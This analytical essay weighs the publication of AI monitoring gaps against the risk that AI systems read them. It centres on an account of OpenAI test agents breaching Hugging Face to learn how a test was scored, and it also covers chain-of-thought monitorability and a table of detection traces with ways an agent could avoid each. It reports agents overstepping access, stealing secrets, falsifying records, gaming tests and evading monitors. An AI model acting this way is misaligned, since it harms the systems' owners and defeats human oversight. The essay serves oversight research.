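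Better recording would not have fixed the early failures. On 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, the responders had an alert, had traced it to the right test and had found the message board. A week later, the leaders handling the outage still did not know about the message board, although others in the company had seen it in use since May.

The delay on 19 July between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests also gave agents time to read 956 passwords and other secrets from one of OpenAI's own stores.

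OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But the company was judging its own product on events it already knew about, and it had used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. The alert of 27 June also came much earlier than the hypothetical page would have, but did not stop anything. An alert raises *d*, the share of events caught in time, only if the person who gets it recognises the danger and can end the run.

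### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents used flaws in its software and passwords that its users had accidentally exposed online to run commands on dozens of its servers. The company's security system, which uses a language model to sort real signals from noise, flagged the intrusion. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had closed the way in, replaced the stolen credentials and told law enforcement, but it did not know which model had carried out the attack.

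The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials only after the alert of 19 July, among files that the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Comparing the two sets of records connected the cases within a day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

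Hugging Face's post probably helped OpenAI make the connection, because OpenAI's investigators knew there was an unexplained attack to compare with their own. The post did not trigger the alert, though, and the evidence that settled the question was in private logs.

Hugging Face first sent its records to commercial AI models for analysis, but their guardrails blocked the attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines, and says it analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Hugging Face hosts downloadable models, so it has a commercial interest in this account, though it said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

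On 27 July the company published a much fuller technical timeline. It released the details "because the technique matters more than the incident", according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the test, according to a summary quoted in Schneier's (2026) *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The programmer Willison (2026) called the timeline a "crash-course in modern adversarial security approaches", which makes it useful to attackers as well as defenders. Hugging Face had closed its own holes, so *T* was over there, but other platforms may have similar holes.

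At least one security company, Elastic, used the timeline to help defenders by matching each stage of the attack to detection rules that its customers could switch on. Elastic's post is also an advertisement, since it presents the attack as a type of behaviour that the company's product already monitors for.

### What the August reports left out

OpenAI's technical report times many events to the minute. It withholds the names of the third company, which it calls Organization 1, and the unreleased model behind most of the attack. It also only briefly explains why staff let the test continue in June, because OpenAI was still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*,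 noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

On the same day, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, had spent six days working at OpenAI's offices. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack.

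OpenAI told the outside investigators not to judge its safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs, so their report on the monitoring failure did not assess the monitoring itself. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. Citing intellectual property, it removed some figures and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators said they had noted any other redactions that were important to their conclusions.

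That assurance is valuable because the readers who vouched for the redactions had seen the full text. But a passage removed to protect trade secrets may be of no use to an attacker, in which case removing it reduces outside scrutiny without improving security.

The investigators accepted no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that they depend on good relations with AI companies, and that the wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators had influenced their drafting.

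OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of that sample, OpenAI gave them 1,196 more, some overlapping, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The larger set led the investigators to expand and revise their report considerably.

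OpenAI's report presents the attack mainly as a search for the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since they already had a way to produce the answers. OpenAI's blog post also describes this interest in the scorer, so the two accounts overlap. The difference in emphasis still affects the fix, because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that is trying to learn how it is scored.

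The reports are also hard to reconcile on how far readers can trust the transcripts. OpenAI says it observed attempts to falsify an agent's record, but none affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed, all small and easy to spot. Both statements can be true if they concern different copies of the record. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not address the difference.

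The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR says a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators spoke with nine researchers in some depth and got most of the relevant transcripts, but they could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, and their remit did not cover training. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation, and wanted access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes.

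The three investigators had far too much text to read alone, so they had help reading the transcripts from agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made errors and sometimes described misconduct too charitably. The investigators noticed no lies by the agents but said they could not rule them out.

### A published check that the agents read

During the July intrusion, a monitored system adapted to a publication about how people would check it. Once they had internet access, some agents read the research paper and public code for ExploitGym, which describe a check on whether an agent obtained its answer by attacking the intended flaw. The agents had found an easier way to get the answers and wrote in their reasoning that the check would disqualify them.

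OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The agents still spent days trying to falsify the evidence it would have examined, and Wijk and colleagues say this effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. Adapting was easy for the agents because they could already work for a very long time and share what they learned.

Publishing the scoring method was hardly the main cause. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. That group accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent that could have stopped and reported a broken task would have had less reason to look for a way round it. Accurate information might even have prevented the attack. An agent that knew there was no check could have submitted its stolen answer and finished without attacking Hugging Face, though this would still have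 spoiled the test.

### Repairs and commitments after July

OpenAI followed coordinated disclosure for the flaws in Artifactory. It reported the first one to JFrog on 6 July and others later, and helped test the patches. By 28 July, JFrog's release notes listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI, according to Willison. The detailed report came a month later, when JFrog's customers could already install the fixes, though some may not have.

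OpenAI made more drastic changes to its own systems. It shut down the main model, removed Artifactory from the test environment, tightened the sandboxes and paused one kind of training for its newest models. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. For models in Astra's class, it requires this monitoring for all tool use.

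A severe alert now goes to staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The default was the opposite on 27 June, when the test kept running because nobody had decided it was dangerous enough to stop.

Publication cannot have caused most of these repairs, since they began on 20 July or soon after. Expecting to publish may have made them faster or more thorough, as with the vendors that improve their products before a MITRE test. The more certain benefit is that outsiders can ask about the report's specific promises, and other developers can look for the same mistakes in their own systems. None of these accounts describes an attacker who used the reports.

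### Astra's harder-to-read reasoning

OpenAI was thus relying more on chain-of-thought monitoring while preparing a model whose reasoning would reveal less. The technology publication The Information was the first to disclose part of the problem. In early September it reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that lets a model do some of its reasoning without writing it in ordinary language. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm, because the company had limited its use of the design.

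OpenAI then published its own measurements of monitorability, the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. The LessWrong essay *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes this definition from the system card, the document in which OpenAI describes a model's tests and risks. OpenAI measured monitorability under ordinary conditions and under adversarial ones, in which it tried to get the model to evade the monitor.

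Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessors. Its system card describes "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for GPT-5.6 Sol, as quoted by The Stack. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that, in one test, telling the model about a monitor could make it write disproportionately less reasoning. A person who wants to misuse the model learns little from this result. The model itself may need only to be told that a monitor exists, so adapting took almost no effort in that test.

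OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade the monitors. It also says that OpenAI has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text, and that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI makes the same points in the system card.

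The last of these points is the main reassurance, and OpenAI cited it when deciding to release the model. But a count of violations includes only those the tests detected. The count is more convincing where the tests scored Astra's actions than where they relied on what it wrote.

OpenAI gave no date for a repair. Tomek Korbak, one of its researchers, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now" and that the company was still trying to explain and reverse the decline. According to the LessWrong essay, such monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job within a year. If so, *T* for this gap will last at least as long as people use the model.

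Publication still helps anyone who has to interpret a clean result, much as the CTBTO's detection limit helps readers judge a claim that no nuclear test took place. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one run out of 100, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of those runs and never raises a false alarm. A run that passes has about a 0.1 per cent chance of containing undetected misbehaviour. If the monitor catches only 60 per cent, the chance rises to about 0.4 per cent. In this invented example, a customer who does not know that the catch rate has fallen will underestimate the chance of undetected misbehaviour by a factor of about four.

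### What a monitor can learn from one record

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) shows when more capable monitors cannot close such gaps. It measures performance by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad records that a monitor flags and the share of clean records that it passes. Tossing a coin gives 50 per cent.

Suppose the monitor flags every record in some set B. Write P₁(B) for the chance that a bad run produces a record in B, and P₀(B) for the chance that a clean run does. Then

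**balanced accuracy = ½[P₁(B) + 1 − P₀(B)] = ½ + ½[P₁(B) − P₀(B)]**

The best monitor uses the B that makes the difference in the last bracket as large as possible. This largest difference is the total variation distance (TV). It is 0 if bad and clean runs produce the same records equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same record. No monitor that reads a single record, however capable, can do better than ½ + ½TV.

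Xu's main example is an assistant that serves many customers and may leak one customer's data to another. Suppose a user asks for her delivery address and the assistant gives her someone else's. The record looks the same as it would if the address were hers, so the total variation distance (TV) between the records of leaks and of correct answers is 0, and no monitor can score above 50 per cent. If the assistant gives a blood type instead of an address in 40 per cent of the leaks, TV is 0.4 and the best possible score is 70 per cent.

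Actual monitors often fall short of the limit. When every leak was of the wrong type, a 20-line program caught them all, but nine language models averaged 60.9 per cent. Adding one sentence that told the monitor to check whether the answer was of the right type raised the average for seven of the models from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent. The same sentence made no difference when the record contained no evidence.

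Additional data did help. When Xu ran the same request again with another customer's data changed, and gave the monitor both results and a rule for comparing them, accuracy rose to 90 per cent. Asking the monitor to imagine the second run left accuracy at 50.4 per cent. But a rule that compared only the requested answer caught just 1.4 per cent of leaks elsewhere in the response, while a rule that looked for any difference caught 90.4 per cent of those leaks but also flagged three quarters of clean responses.

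The bound is a standard mathematical result and does not depend on these experiments. The percentages are less general because they come mostly from artificial conversations and partly from older models such as GPT-4o. Xu says that the extension to a model that deliberately underperforms, or behaves differently when it detects a test, is only an analogy. Rerunning an agent that can act on the outside world may also be expensive or dangerous.

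Wijk and colleagues faced the same limit at OpenAI. They found no sign that agents had extensively rewritten their transcripts, but noted that successful tampering might be undetectable from a transcript. If so, a better reader of the same transcript would not help. Hugging Face's logs might help, because they are another company's separate record of the same events.

To check how complete their transcripts were, the investigators also picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

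The same argument applies to Astra. If its chain of thought contains less about misbehaviour, the reasoning in good and bad runs looks more alike, which lowers the limit on how well any monitor can distinguish them from the reasoning alone. Records of commands and network traffic may still distinguish the runs. OpenAI's results do not show how much of the decline comes from missing evidence and how much from monitors failing to use the evidence available. Better instructions would help only with the second problem.

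### Who can act on a published gap

The Hugging Face case supports outside investigation more clearly than it supports publishing monitoring gaps. Hugging Face found the intrusion using its own logs, and METR got its results through private access. Both found something that OpenAI had missed or described differently, but neither was responding to a published gap.

On 26 May, agents in a different experiment used exposed Hugging Face passwords to write to the site. If OpenAI had recognised this and warned Hugging Face privately, Hugging Face could have cancelled those passwords and started looking for others more than six weeks before the intrusion. A public announcement at that point would have added some risk, because the route to the internet was still open to other agents. But the agents were already finding such routes independently and telling one another about them.

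When no repair is expected for a gap, publishing it reduces harm only if fewer harmful events go uncaught as a result. Suppose outsiders who learn of Astra's weakness check their own records more carefully, and the share of harmful events caught rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The uncaught share then falls from 50 to 40 per cent, so publication reduces harm as long as the total number of harmful events, including accidents, rises by less than 25 per cent.

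OpenAI's statement will probably lead to few additional incidents of human misuse, since it describes a weakness in general terms and gives no method. Its effect on the models themselves is harder to estimate, because later models may learn from published text. The gain in detection depends on customers, cloud companies and websites that keep records of what agents do on their systems. A reader who can see only the agent's own reasoning gets a warning but no new way to catch the agent misbehaving.

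## Detection methods for AI systems that can read what is published

People outside the AI companies can search public records for misbehaving AI systems, much as university seismologists look for nuclear tests in open recordings. To work together, they have to tell one another what to look for. But an AI system may read what they publish, during training or while it is working.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues studied how outsiders could detect AI systems operating outside human control, and whether they could safely publish their methods. They wrote the paper for Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and Arcadia Impact published it in June 2026. They recommend publishing the general framework but sharing the detailed signs of a rogue system only with restricted groups of practitioners.

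### Traces that outsiders could look for

The team spent 12 weeks reviewing literature from four fields and interviewing 14 practitioners, including security engineers, human rights investigators and people who track weapons programmes through public sources. It ran no experiments and calls its framework exploratory.

The paper considers two scenarios. In the first, an agent escapes its developer's control and gathers computing power and money. In the second, an institution gives an AI system wide powers, and the system gradually departs from what its operators want while its explanations keep them satisfied. Bollinger and colleagues recommend starting with the second, because today's AI systems already have the abilities it requires. They cite a December 2025 incident in which an Amazon coding agent, assigned to fix a routine bug, instead deleted and rebuilt the whole live system, causing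 a 13-hour outage.

The paper lists twelve traces that such systems might leave and rates how feasible each is to detect and how much it would reveal. The table shows seven of them. The last column is an inference from the paper's descriptions.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value | What an agent would have to do to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of misbehaviour that users post | High | High | Keep users from noticing |
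| Far more work or skill than the task needs | High | High | Do only what the task needs |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High | Run a model on hardware it controls |
| Plausible explanations that hide what the system is doing | Medium | High | Make its records match its explanations |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Low from public sources, high with regulators' access | High | Stay put, or use accounts that look authorised |
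| Budgets and purchases that drift from an institution's stated aims | High | Medium | Keep its influence on spending small |
| Activity without breaks | Medium | Low | Pause at night |

Nonstop activity is the easiest trace for an AI system to avoid leaving. Interviewees discussed an agent that had worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, but they expected that people could instruct future agents to keep office hours and take lunch breaks.

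Network traffic is much harder to avoid. Only a few cloud companies run the most advanced models, so an agent that depends on one of these models has to contact the company running it for every step of its reasoning. To avoid this, the agent would need its own hardware and probably a weaker model. But outsiders can't see most of this traffic. The paper's summary says outsiders can monitor it without special access, but later chapters say the best data belong to the cloud companies and that outsiders will need agreements or regulation to get them. Public sources such as Certificate Transparency logs may reveal some unexpected connections.

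The high rating for excessive work is less reliable. Three experts agreed that a system's output is the best sign that no human is directing it. For example, a human attacker might disguise one function in a program, while an AI agent might disguise the entire program. The ratings are supposed to account for agents that try to hide, but an agent that had read this advice could do less work.

Nobody had tested the framework on a real case, because the paper found no confirmed incident of a rogue AI system. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Their attack, which was over the scoring of a test, fits the second trace in the table, but the evidence that identified the agents was in private logs. Watching for traffic to AI companies would probably not have helped, since OpenAI was running the agents itself. The case supports the paper's warning that public sources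 can add to other monitoring but not replace it.

### A public framework and restricted signatures

Bollinger and colleagues expect that AI systems will eventually be able to read papers like theirs and act on them. They see "no clean solution" to this. Their compromise is to publish the analytical framework but share detailed signatures, the specific patterns that identify an AI agent, only within restricted groups.

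Proponents of the method reject full secrecy because they consider open participation one of its main strengths. An analyst can follow purchases of AI chips in company filings, a researcher can watch the sites where people share models, and a programmer can report an agent's odd behaviour on a forum. No single institution could cover all of these sources.

The compromise gives up part of that strength. The programmer can report an agent that ignores its instructions without any secret knowledge, but she can't recognise a web address typical of AI agents unless somebody has shown her the pattern. Some interviewees also said that in cybersecurity, signatures written by people have worked better than automatic alerts for unusual activity. If the same is true of AI agents, the compromise gives the public the less effective part of the method.

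The paper also publishes some fairly specific signatures, such as misplaced emojis in automated system checks and agents that repair the security hole they used to get in. It recommends a shared database of the web addresses, cloud companies and quirks of language that agents favour, as a "community resource" that could belong to an existing intelligence-sharing group. Whether this fits the compromise depends on whether the group vets its members.

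A simple example shows when restricting a signature makes sense. Suppose vetted groups can watch 20 per cent of the places where a certain signature might appear, and publishing it would bring in enough volunteers to watch 60 per cent. Agents that read about the signature may stop leaving it. If a share *a* of them do so, then

**share caught after publication = 0.6 × (1 − *a*)**

In this invented example, the vetted groups alone catch 20 per cent, and publication catches more as long as fewer than two thirds of the agents adapt. If half of the agents would have hidden the signature without reading about it, the vetted groups catch only 10 per cent, and publication catches more until five sixths of the agents adapt.

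This suggests sorting signatures by how hard it is for an agent to adapt to them, whereas Bollinger and colleagues sort them by level of detail. The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions about what to publish. A precise description of traffic to AI companies could be public, because agents can do little to avoid that traffic. But even a vague remark that agents work through the night gives an agent enough information to change its hours.

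Systems that aren't hiding don't adapt to published detection methods. If Amazon's agent deleted a live system because it seemed the quickest way to fix a bug, publishing the warning signs would have no downside and might help other companies notice similar behavior sooner. Restricting publication is therefore hardest to justify in the scenario the paper recommends monitoring first. However, the paper is inconsistent about that scenario. It describes the system as merely trying to succeed at its task, but elsewhere says that a capable one would probably start by finding out how its institution monitors it.

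### What the Loss of Control Observatory collects

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already collects the first trace in the table through its Loss of Control Observatory, which searches the social network X for posts in which people show an AI system misbehaving. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports what the Observatory found between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. The search covered scheming, which the paper defines as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what an AI system's developers or users want, and related behaviour such as ignoring an instruction.

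The search found 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI together with words for deception or alarm and contained an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and their screenshots and scored each post out of nine, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. It gave 895 posts a score of five or more. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

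Most of the evidence is modest. The model gave 516 of the incidents a five, which means misbehaviour is a better explanation than an ordinary error, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. No incident scored nine, and only one scored eight. In that incident, an agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him for "gatekeeping". The agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained nothing directing it to behave like this.

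Other agents got around restrictions. One lost access to the chat service Discord and took over another agent's account to keep posting. When a second AI model refused to help another coding agent, the agent persuaded it by claiming the work was for people with hearing impairments. Most of the harm was minor or reversible, but one agent asked to clear a cache erased a user's whole drive, including years of photographs.

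Incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, so more talk about scheming doesn't fully explain the increase. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that people may have been using more agents or getting better at documenting what went wrong, so the count can't show whether a typical agent became more likely to misbehave.

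The scoring was also checked on only 52 posts, which two experts scored. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and Claude's agreement with their joint score was 0.77. A joint score is easier to agree with because it smooths out each person's quirks, so the higher figure doesn't show that Claude is a better judge than the experts.

The larger limitation is that the Observatory depends on users. It records an incident only if somebody notices the behaviour, takes a screenshot or shares the chat, and posts it publicly in words the search recognises. If an agent successfully deceives its user, the Observatory has nothing to collect. The team found no clear cases of written reasoning that misrepresented how a model had reached its answer, and suggests users may find this hard to spot. Bollinger and colleagues add that people check an agent's work less carefully once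 it has proved useful, so the number of posts could fall while misbehaviour increases.

The Observatory has published its scoring rules and the full instructions it gives Claude. This probably helps AI agents very little, because an agent has to keep its user from noticing, and the scoring rules don't cover how to do that. The rules are more useful to a person who wants to plant a false incident, since they describe what makes a post convincing. Anyone can alter a screenshot, though the team says nobody can fake a shared chat link. Bollinger and colleagues mention a social network supposedly reserved for AI agents where people ran or directed many of the accounts.

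Openness helps here because other researchers can repeat the search, apply it to another site or challenge a score. Bollinger and colleagues rate this method the most immediately usable. Their rating isn't fully independent, though, because Shaffer Shane was their expert adviser.

### Two ways for a model to become a reader

Published text can reach a model through its training data. Developers collect huge amounts of text from the web and train the model to predict it. The model can then apply something it learned even when nobody mentions it. For instance, a model trained on articles about monitoring might infer that someone is likely to read its reasoning.

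Training is a slow route, since a new article can influence only models that finish training after it appears. If an operator closes a monitoring gap within a few months, the gap may be gone before any such model is in use. The delay gives no protection if the gap stays open for years.

A model can also read published work by searching the web during a task. An agent with a browser can read an article's exact text on the day it is published, even if the article wasn't in its training data. OpenAI's agents did this in July when they looked up how ExploitGym checked its answers.

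That is close to a model using a published monitoring gap, but the agents were taking a test, not working for customers, and they had read about a check rather than a gap. Neither the accounts of the intrusion nor the Observatory's published examples show a deployed model finding a published gap and using it on its own initiative.

Models sometimes act on guesses about who is watching. The Observatory collected reasoning in which Google's Gemini mistook an ordinary conversation for a test. In one case it planned to agree with the user's good points to "look objective". The transcripts don't show whether Gemini's suspicion came from reading about tests.

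A model can also tell a person what it has read. Patrick Fussell, who leads a team that simulates attacks on IBM's customers, writes in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that attackers once needed skill and practice to use a published technique, which gave defenders time to prepare. He thinks models trained on such publications are shortening that delay. His article is an opinion piece without measurements, but attackers' use of AI to turn published patches into working attacks also suggests that the delay is shrinking.

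### What changing the training text did

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI in the training data changes how a model behaves. They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first version learned from ordinary web text, and the second from the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, which described AI systems misbehaving for the third version and behaving well for the fourth. The invented documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text.

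The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions. Each described a situation with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers wanted. In one question, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on articles and similar sources, and wrote the added documents to match them. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

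| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions they did not cover. The documents about misbehaviour added six percentage points on the questions they covered and nothing on the others. A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so the third model's score of 51 per cent doesn't show that it preferred to misbehave.

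Developers normally train a model further to make it helpful and safe. After Tice and colleagues did this and told their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the one first trained on text about good behaviour. Even the model first trained on text about misbehaviour now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. One possible explanation is that further training corrects bad behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to recognise it.

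These results give little reason to stop publishing accounts of AI misbehaviour. The researchers wrote an average of 2,780 documents about misbehaviour for each matching question, far more than a single incident report would add, and saw only a small effect. Removing text had a larger effect, but the filter took out nearly all discussion of AI, so the result doesn't show which kind of text mattered.

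The study also tested small models on short questions with two options. Tice and colleagues say the scores measure tendencies, not the ability to carry out a harmful plan. They trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Above all, the experiment didn't test knowledge of monitoring, because the added documents described how AI systems behave, not where monitoring was absent. Tice and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that detailed writing on chain-of-thought monitoring could help models infer when someone is observing their reasoning. A direct test would be to train one model on a description of a real monitoring gap in a test environment, train another without it, and compare how often each used the gap. Without such a test, nobody knows how much publication raises *h* through training data.

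### Keeping text away from models

An author can put a marker string in a document, along with a request that AI developers leave any file containing the string out of their training data. The string is a long sequence of characters that appears nowhere else, so a developer can find and remove marked files with a simple search, without judging what they are about.

The method fails if a developer doesn't run the search, or if someone quotes or summarises the document without copying the string. The more attention a report on a monitoring gap gets, the more copies without the string there will be. The string also doesn't stop an agent from reading the document on the web, and an agent could search for the string to find material that authors wanted to keep from it.

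Developers can also filter their training data by subject, which catches summaries and copies too. Tice and colleagues used lists of words and phrases to find documents that discussed AI or portrayed other intelligent non-human characters negatively. They removed 9.3 per cent of the documents from the main stage of training and replaced them with repeats of other documents. The filtered model averaged 48 per cent on seven tests of general ability, against 49 per cent for the unfiltered one, so the direct loss of ability was small. They also cite earlier research in which strict filtering kept models from learning particular technical topics.

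A filter that removes everything about monitoring also removes material that could make a model useful to defenders. The Observatory relies on a language model to recognise scheming, and Bollinger and colleagues think any large monitoring effort will have to use AI. Defenders can partly solve this by supplying the missing knowledge when needed, as the Observatory does by giving Claude definitions and examples.

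Like marker strings, a training filter has no effect on live search. It also doesn't stop an agent with access to a company's systems from finding the monitoring software there on its own. Filtering is most useful for details that an agent couldn't easily discover and that would stay valuable for years.

Restricted disclosure works against both routes because text kept off the public web doesn't appear in ordinary training data or search results. Fussell expects leading security researchers to move towards restricted disclosure and sees early signs of this, such as conference speakers who describe a technique but withhold the full code. He admits that newcomers will find it harder to learn and that companies that base their detection rules on public research will have to pay for private partnerships. Smaller organisations may not be able to afford them.

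Secrecy can also fail within a vetted group. Members may paste a signature into an AI tool whose provider keeps the text for training. The Observatory uses only models that don't retain its inputs for training, although it does this to protect the privacy of the people whose posts it collects. A member's own AI agents may also have permission to read the group's files, including those that explain how to detect such agents. To keep signatures away from AI systems, a group therefore has to control what software its members use as well as who the members are.

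## Laws and audits that publish a gap but withhold its details

If only a vetted group knows about a monitoring gap, nobody outside the group can ask when it will be closed. Many auditors and lawmakers have therefore chosen to let the public know that a gap exists and roughly how serious it is, but to let only vetted readers know where it is and how to exploit it. For example, the car park's operator could announce that one of its ten areas has no working camera, but tell only the police and its insurer that it is the north stairwell.

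Publishing a gap while withholding its details works only if the announcement does little to help thieves. Someone who has seen the full plan also needs to confirm that the operator is withholding no more than necessary.

### The airport screening tests

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers at American airports. The inspector general of its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, tests the screening by sending undercover staff through checkpoints with mock explosives and banned weapons. In *Frustrated Travelers*, his Senate testimony as inspector general, Roth (2016) counted eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004.

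On 1 June 2015, ABC News reported that airport screeners had failed 67 of 70 undercover tests in one audit, according to officials quoted in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). One tester set off an alarm, but the officer who patted him down missed the mock explosive taped to his back. The inspector general's report, including the failure rate, was secret. Jeh Johnson, the secretary of homeland security, said it was "not appropriate or prudent to publicly describe" the results, according to TheBlaze's *Homeland Security Secretary Responds Forcefully* (2015).

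Johnson did publish his response that evening. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Changes at TSA following Homeland Security airport probe*, his main orders to the TSA were to revise its screening procedures immediately, retrain every officer, retest its equipment and continue the covert tests. Defense Daily's *Classified IG Report Critical of TSA Prompts Johnson to Examine Screeners* reports that he also set up a team of senior officials to report on progress every two weeks. The TSA's acting head lost his post, which The Washington Times (2015) attributes to the disclosure.

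The leak probably sped up some of this, but it is hard to say how much. Associated Press (2015) reported that Johnson gave his orders after the inspector general briefed him, so he already knew the findings and may have had some of the changes ready.

The leak revealed very little about how to get a weapon through a checkpoint, but it did reveal the odds of getting caught. Publishing high odds can deter people, as with patrols, but these odds were low. Suppose an attacker gains 1 by getting a weapon past the screeners and loses 10 if they catch him. If he thinks they catch half of all weapons, he expects to lose 4.5 and doesn't try. If he thinks they catch three in 70, he expects to gain about 0.5. A figure for severity can thus increase *h*, the number of hostile uses, even if it doesn't reveal location or method.

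The testers' job was to beat the system, so an ordinary attacker would probably have done worse. Johnson complained that such numbers "never look good out of context", but he could not give much context without discussing a secret report. ABC reported tests at dozens of airports, but Roth later described tests at eight. If both were describing the same tests, which seems likely, the public had the wrong idea of their scale for almost four months.

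The official summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), came out on 22 September. The Washington Times reported that Roth blamed technology, human error and the TSA's procedures, and said his staff had found "layers of security simply missing".

Two years later, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) again reported vulnerabilities in the screeners' performance and equipment. The public summary gave no failure rate, so readers could not tell from it whether the retraining had worked. A later summary of tests on checked baggage revealed even less. According to HSToday, the inspector general made three recommendations and the TSA agreed to all of them. The public does not know what they were, so it cannot check whether the TSA has carried them out.

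### Inspections of nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects nuclear power plants for security as well as safety. The NRC's *Possible Improvements to the Level of Openness and Transparency of Information* (2008) explains that almost everything about these security inspections was public before September 2001. People could look up the violations at their local plant and compare them with those at similar plants. The NRC withheld only specific protective details, such as the layout of alarms and the guards' weapons, training and response times.

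The NRC had considered whether this would help saboteurs. According to comments by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2008), a campaign group that often criticises the NRC, people debated the question when the agency designed its reactor oversight scheme around 1999 and decided that the published findings posed no undue risk. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC took its website down, reviewed the question, reached the same conclusion and put the findings back.

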